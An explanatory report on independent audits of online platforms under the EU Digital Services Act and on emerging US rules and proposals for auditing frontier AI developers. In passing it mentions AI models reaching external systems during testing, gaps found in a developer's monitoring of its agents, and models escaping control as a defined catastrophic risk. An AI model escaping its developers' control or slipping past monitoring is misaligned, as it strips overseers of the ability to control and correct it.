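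Some of this caution is reasonable, because Article 37 audits require a high degree of certainty, and evidence held by a regulator could change a conclusion. But Holznagel finds no provision in the Act that allows auditors to skip an obligation because the Commission is investigating it. A platform's need to protect sensitive information would justify removing passages from the public report, but not skipping the audit work. EY also could not blame a lack of cooperation, since it reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. By late 2025 the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted the practice.

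Holznagel's argument is stronger, because an auditor can report what it found and warn that the Commission may know more. If auditors stay silent, readers get the least independent information about the obligations that most worry the regulator.

### How X replaced its auditor

FTI's audit of X showed that an auditor could assess a platform's compliance with obligations the Commission was already investigating. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its obligations on systemic risk. FTI still reached conclusions on those obligations in 2024, and several were negative. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed but did not provide it.

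FTI also criticised X's assessment of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a way of reducing risk, but FTI expected it also to consider the risks of leaving the posts up. This criticism addressed the assessment's substance, whereas other auditors had mostly commented on procedure. In all, FTI found X non-compliant on nine obligations.

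X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the 2025 audit it hired BDO, an accountancy firm that belongs to the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's guidance and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, BDO's other conclusions were all positive or positive with comments, but BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations.

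BDO cited the investigation as a reason to make no findings on the obligations where FTI had been most critical, which anyone who had read the group's guidance could have predicted. X had earlier used the same investigation as a reason to reject FTI's findings. However, the Act allows a platform to change auditors, and X may have fixed some of the problems in the meantime. There is also no public evidence of why X chose BDO.

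### What the Commission found later

The Commission's later decisions can partly check the auditors' work, but only where the auditors reached a conclusion. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for breaches that included a misleading verification badge and an inadequate public database of advertisements. The decision did not rule on systemic risk. FTI's audit was not entirely reliable. In 2024 it found that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data, even though the Commission had already issued preliminary findings to the contrary. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for improving transparency and researchers' access and gave it six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X is challenging the fine, and Law360's *US Backs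 Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government is joining its side.

More often, the Commission acted where auditors had said nothing. KPMG gave no conclusion in 2024 on TikTok's database of advertisements, and TikTok later made binding commitments to improve it. KPMG also reached no verdict on 19 of AliExpress's obligations because of an investigation. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act. The same month it reached preliminary findings against Temu, which had published no audit by the end of 2025. The Commission has not yet made a final decision in either case. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Temu penalised individual shops but not the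 traders behind them, who could keep selling through other shops.

These cases are too few to measure auditors' accuracy, and a disclaimer gives no opinion to check. The cases do show that the Commission could reach conclusions on matters that auditors had left open. The Commission has powers that auditors lack, and it took years over some of the cases, so auditors might not have been able to find the same breaches. But an audit adds little to enforcement if it stops when an investigation begins.

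### Is the payment the problem?

X's change of auditor fits the critics' view that companies will pay for the auditor they want. Other cases fit it less well. X had also paid its previous auditor, FTI, which still made nine findings of non-compliance. Pornhub kept FTI after a bad result. Wikipedia kept its auditor in 2025 and went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. AliExpress, the only service besides X to change auditors that year, moved from KPMG to FTI. Fear of liability and the lack of agreed criteria could explain much of the accountancy firms' caution even if someone else paid them.

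The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain factories to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' pollution and reported it to the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. Each of these factories was given a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

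Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Under the new one, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the worst polluters cut the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

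The experiment is strong evidence that changing auditors' incentives can change their reports and the behaviour of the companies they check. It does not show that having someone other than the client pay the auditor would be enough, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Gujarat also had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could close factories. Some duties under the DSA are similarly measurable, such as how quickly a platform answers complaints. But no instrument can measure whether a platform has done enough to protect an election, and an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still adopt the platform's definition of "enough". Random assignment would also need more qualified auditors than Europe had in 2024. Similar proposals to pool audit fees for AI developers would face the same difficulty.

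Financial auditing uses a different remedy, in which the client still pays the auditor but a public body supervises it. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Andersen had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made independent members of the client's board responsible for hiring and supervising the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

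Some evidence suggests that inspections help. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries also differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment.

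Inspectors of financial audits can compare an auditor's work with detailed accounting standards, and investors who lose money can sue. Platform auditors have no comparable standards for systemic risk, so an inspector could confirm that EY had followed its procedures without knowing whether those procedures were adequate. Supervision does not prevent all misconduct in accountancy. In late 2025, Britain's accounting regulator fined BDO £6.5 million over false audit evidence, in a case that Albert notes was unrelated to X. A public body was checking BDO's financial audits, but the DSA created no such body to inspect its audit of X.

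## Outside audits of the leading AI developers in the United States

The United States has no federal law that requires outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, recommended in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI where needed. Later that year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53,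 which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe their approach to outside assessment but does not require an audit.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois became the first state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. The law closely follows SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as its most notable addition. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that a company has 90 days after first meeting the law's size thresholds before the requirement applies to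 it.

An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the detailed rules, but it preceded the final text, so the signed law may differ on some points. The audit covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

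The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements. But the developer decides what to promise in its framework, including how dangerous a model must be before extra safeguards apply. Suppose a company promises in its framework to delay any model that fails a test for biological weapons risk. An auditor can check whether staff ran the test, who reviewed the result and whether the release went ahead. The text does not require the auditor to decide whether the test was hard enough. EY's audit of Facebook was similarly limited, because EY judged the company against definitions that Facebook's own management had written.

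The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. These rules are looser than Europe's, which limit how long an auditor can serve a platform and exclude firms that recently sold it other services. Illinois has no register of approved auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent.

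Auditors have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer can require them to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. These restrictions make sense for files that would help a thief steal a model, but they could make it harder for an auditor to keep evidence for a disputed finding. The text does not expressly give auditors a right to run tests on a model. A developer might argue that "materials" means only documents. The auditor would then have to rely on the company's own test results.

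The report must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety, but they must explain in general terms what they removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask to see the report, but they too may receive a redacted version.

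A critical report carries no automatic penalty, but a developer violates the Act if it breaks its own framework, skips the audit or makes false statements about catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could use a critical report to find a case. This goes further than New York City's law, which lets an employer publish a terrible result and carry on. The fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue, while the maximum fine under Europe's Digital Services Act, 6 per cent of turnover, would be $30 million. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so its effect will also depend on whether that office reads the reports more carefully than New York City's enforcement agency read the city's hiring audits.

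### California registers auditors, and Virginia considers it

California's two new laws, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate the auditors. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", private auditors that the state will recognise as competent to assess AI risks. The agency must consider their technical expertise, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they can reach conclusions free of the client's control. The auditors may charge companies a market rate for assessments, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each recognised organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes to its funding.

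The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for reasons such as misrepresenting something in an audit report or keeping poor records. European platform auditors face no comparable inspector. But under SB 813, no developer has to hire one of these organisations. A developer might still do so for protection in court, because an audit against the state's standards will be relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, though it won't settle the case.

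The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, nobody outside the register may offer or conduct an AI audit. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the California bills. If that is right, an auditor who loses registration will have to stop selling audits in the state. Britain's planned register could not force an auditor to stop, because it would be voluntary.

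Illinois therefore requires audits but has no system for approving auditors, while California has such a system but does not require audits. The two states' rules could support each other. Most leading developers have their headquarters in California, so some of the auditors they hire to comply with Illinois law may have to register in California, depending on how it applies its definition of an audit.

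Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend how the state could license verification organisations. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### The White House accord

President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Several of these companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached external systems during testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for. A company sets up internal controls over its models, and an internal team checks them. An independent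 external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix the problems.

Under the plan, the auditor at least checks whether controls work, rather than only reviewing documents, and reports to people other than the managers under review. But the plan creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord states that laws might eventually follow.

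Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the promise does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One might hire a team with wide access and the freedom to decide what to examine, while the other might hire the consultancy that designed its controls to examine only a few of them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who can do the work, but the gap is real.

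On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies to agree on dates. The companies promised to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carried a Reuters report. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date. The deadline for choosing auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors might use. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. There is also no deadline for publishing their findings.

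### What the developers say they want

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, saw the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

In November, Amodei set out a much more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would legally require developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but that does not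 commit them to these rules.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage, for example by promoting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the government regulates its competitors, but a law can limit the burden on small companies, as Illinois did by exempting developers with revenue below $500 million. For audits, capture is more likely to happen through the setting of standards. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, and California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, but they will help write the tests their employers may face.

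Voluntary outside review has already had some effect. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that outside researchers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and the company has since widened that monitoring. OpenAI had no legal duty to give the researchers access, and a developer with more to hide could decline a similar review. Amodei's plan and the Illinois law would both remove that choice, though the Illinois law guarantees auditors less access than the researchers had.

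### Designs for stronger audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a fuller audit, in which auditors would examine how the whole company manages safety and security, check its public claims and judge its practices against outside standards. The use of outside standards matters most for a law like Illinois's, because it would let an auditor criticise a company's framework even if the company had followed it perfectly.

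The paper grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they verify the company's claims continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The levels describe how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusions, so even an audit at the highest level could conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

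Higher levels require more access to confidential information, and therefore stronger security around the audit. They also require auditors to return often, because a developer may release several models in a year and an annual report can describe one it has already replaced. To protect auditors' independence, the paper proposes measures such as disclosing financial ties, standardising the terms on which companies hire auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Standard terms are meant to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, a worry that X's change of auditor raised in Europe.

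These safeguards do not settle who pays. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and fund them. Central funding was only one part of the Gujarat experiment, and it may not be enough alone. If developers could still choose among accredited evaluators, the evaluators would have a reason to please them even if someone else paid. A clearinghouse might do more good by paying for evaluators' training, because six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December and few outside organisations have ever examined a frontier developer closely.

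### Private regulators that can lose their licence

Another approach is to penalise the checkers when they are wrong. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company in the scheme would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of control. The government would check their results and could suspend or revoke the licence of any that fell short.

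For self-driving cars, a government could set a maximum rate of injury crashes per million miles. One private regulator might analyse each car's driving data, while another might rely on test tracks. If the second regulator's clients' cars crashed too often, it could lose its licence and therefore all its business. An ordinary auditor who is too lenient with one client risks much less. The design also suits fields where officials know what the public wants to avoid but not which technical rules would prevent it.

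An early version of California's SB 813 resembled this design. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Developers would have had equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the body that granted it most easily. The final law drops the presumption.

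There is good evidence that licensed private inspectors compete on leniency. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. The state set the pass mark, but drivers chose where to take their cars. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The study did not assign competition at random, so other local differences may explain part of the pattern. Still, many inspectors seem to have considered losing customers a more immediate threat than losing their licences.

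Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes. That could work for car crashes, which are frequent enough to count. The catastrophes Illinois is concerned about may happen once or never, so a private regulator could be far too lenient for years before anyone noticed. A government could instead measure something more common, such as how often expert testers get past a model's safeguards. But it would need its own skilled testers, and a shortage of them is one of the main reasons for turning to private regulators.

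### Insurers that pay for their mistakes

An insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect its customers, demand safeguards and charge careless companies more. American fire insurers supported the product-testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, when electrical wiring was new and often caught fire.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wants to repeat this with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It combines insurance with audits against a standard called AIUC-1. In October 2026, AIUC announced a joint offering with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Desai says it pairs AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on a company's controls over matters such as data security. The agent would undergo technical tests every quarter, which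 suits fast-changing software better than a yearly audit.

The certificate covers agents that businesses sell or use, such as an automated customer service assistant. In the Oxford scheme's terms, it is closer to an application audit than to an audit of the company that trained the underlying model. The financial incentive comes only with the insurance. If a company buys the certificate alone, a mistake may hurt the certifier's reputation, but no insurer has to pay for it.

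Insurers also have little data on which to base their prices. Car insurers can draw on millions of past claims, but AI agents have a short history and the models behind them change every few months. Many losses may also occur at once, because a fault in one model could affect thousands of businesses that use it. Insurers have responded partly by declining to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

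Extreme harms are the hardest to insure. Policies have limits and an insurer cannot lose more than it owns, so beyond some point a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. An insurer might therefore work hard to prevent an AI agent from issuing false refunds, yet have little reason to investigate whether a model could help someone start an epidemic. The American nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only part of the damage that a reactor accident might cause. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy the private insurance available and limited their liability beyond it, while the federal government inspected the reactors itself.
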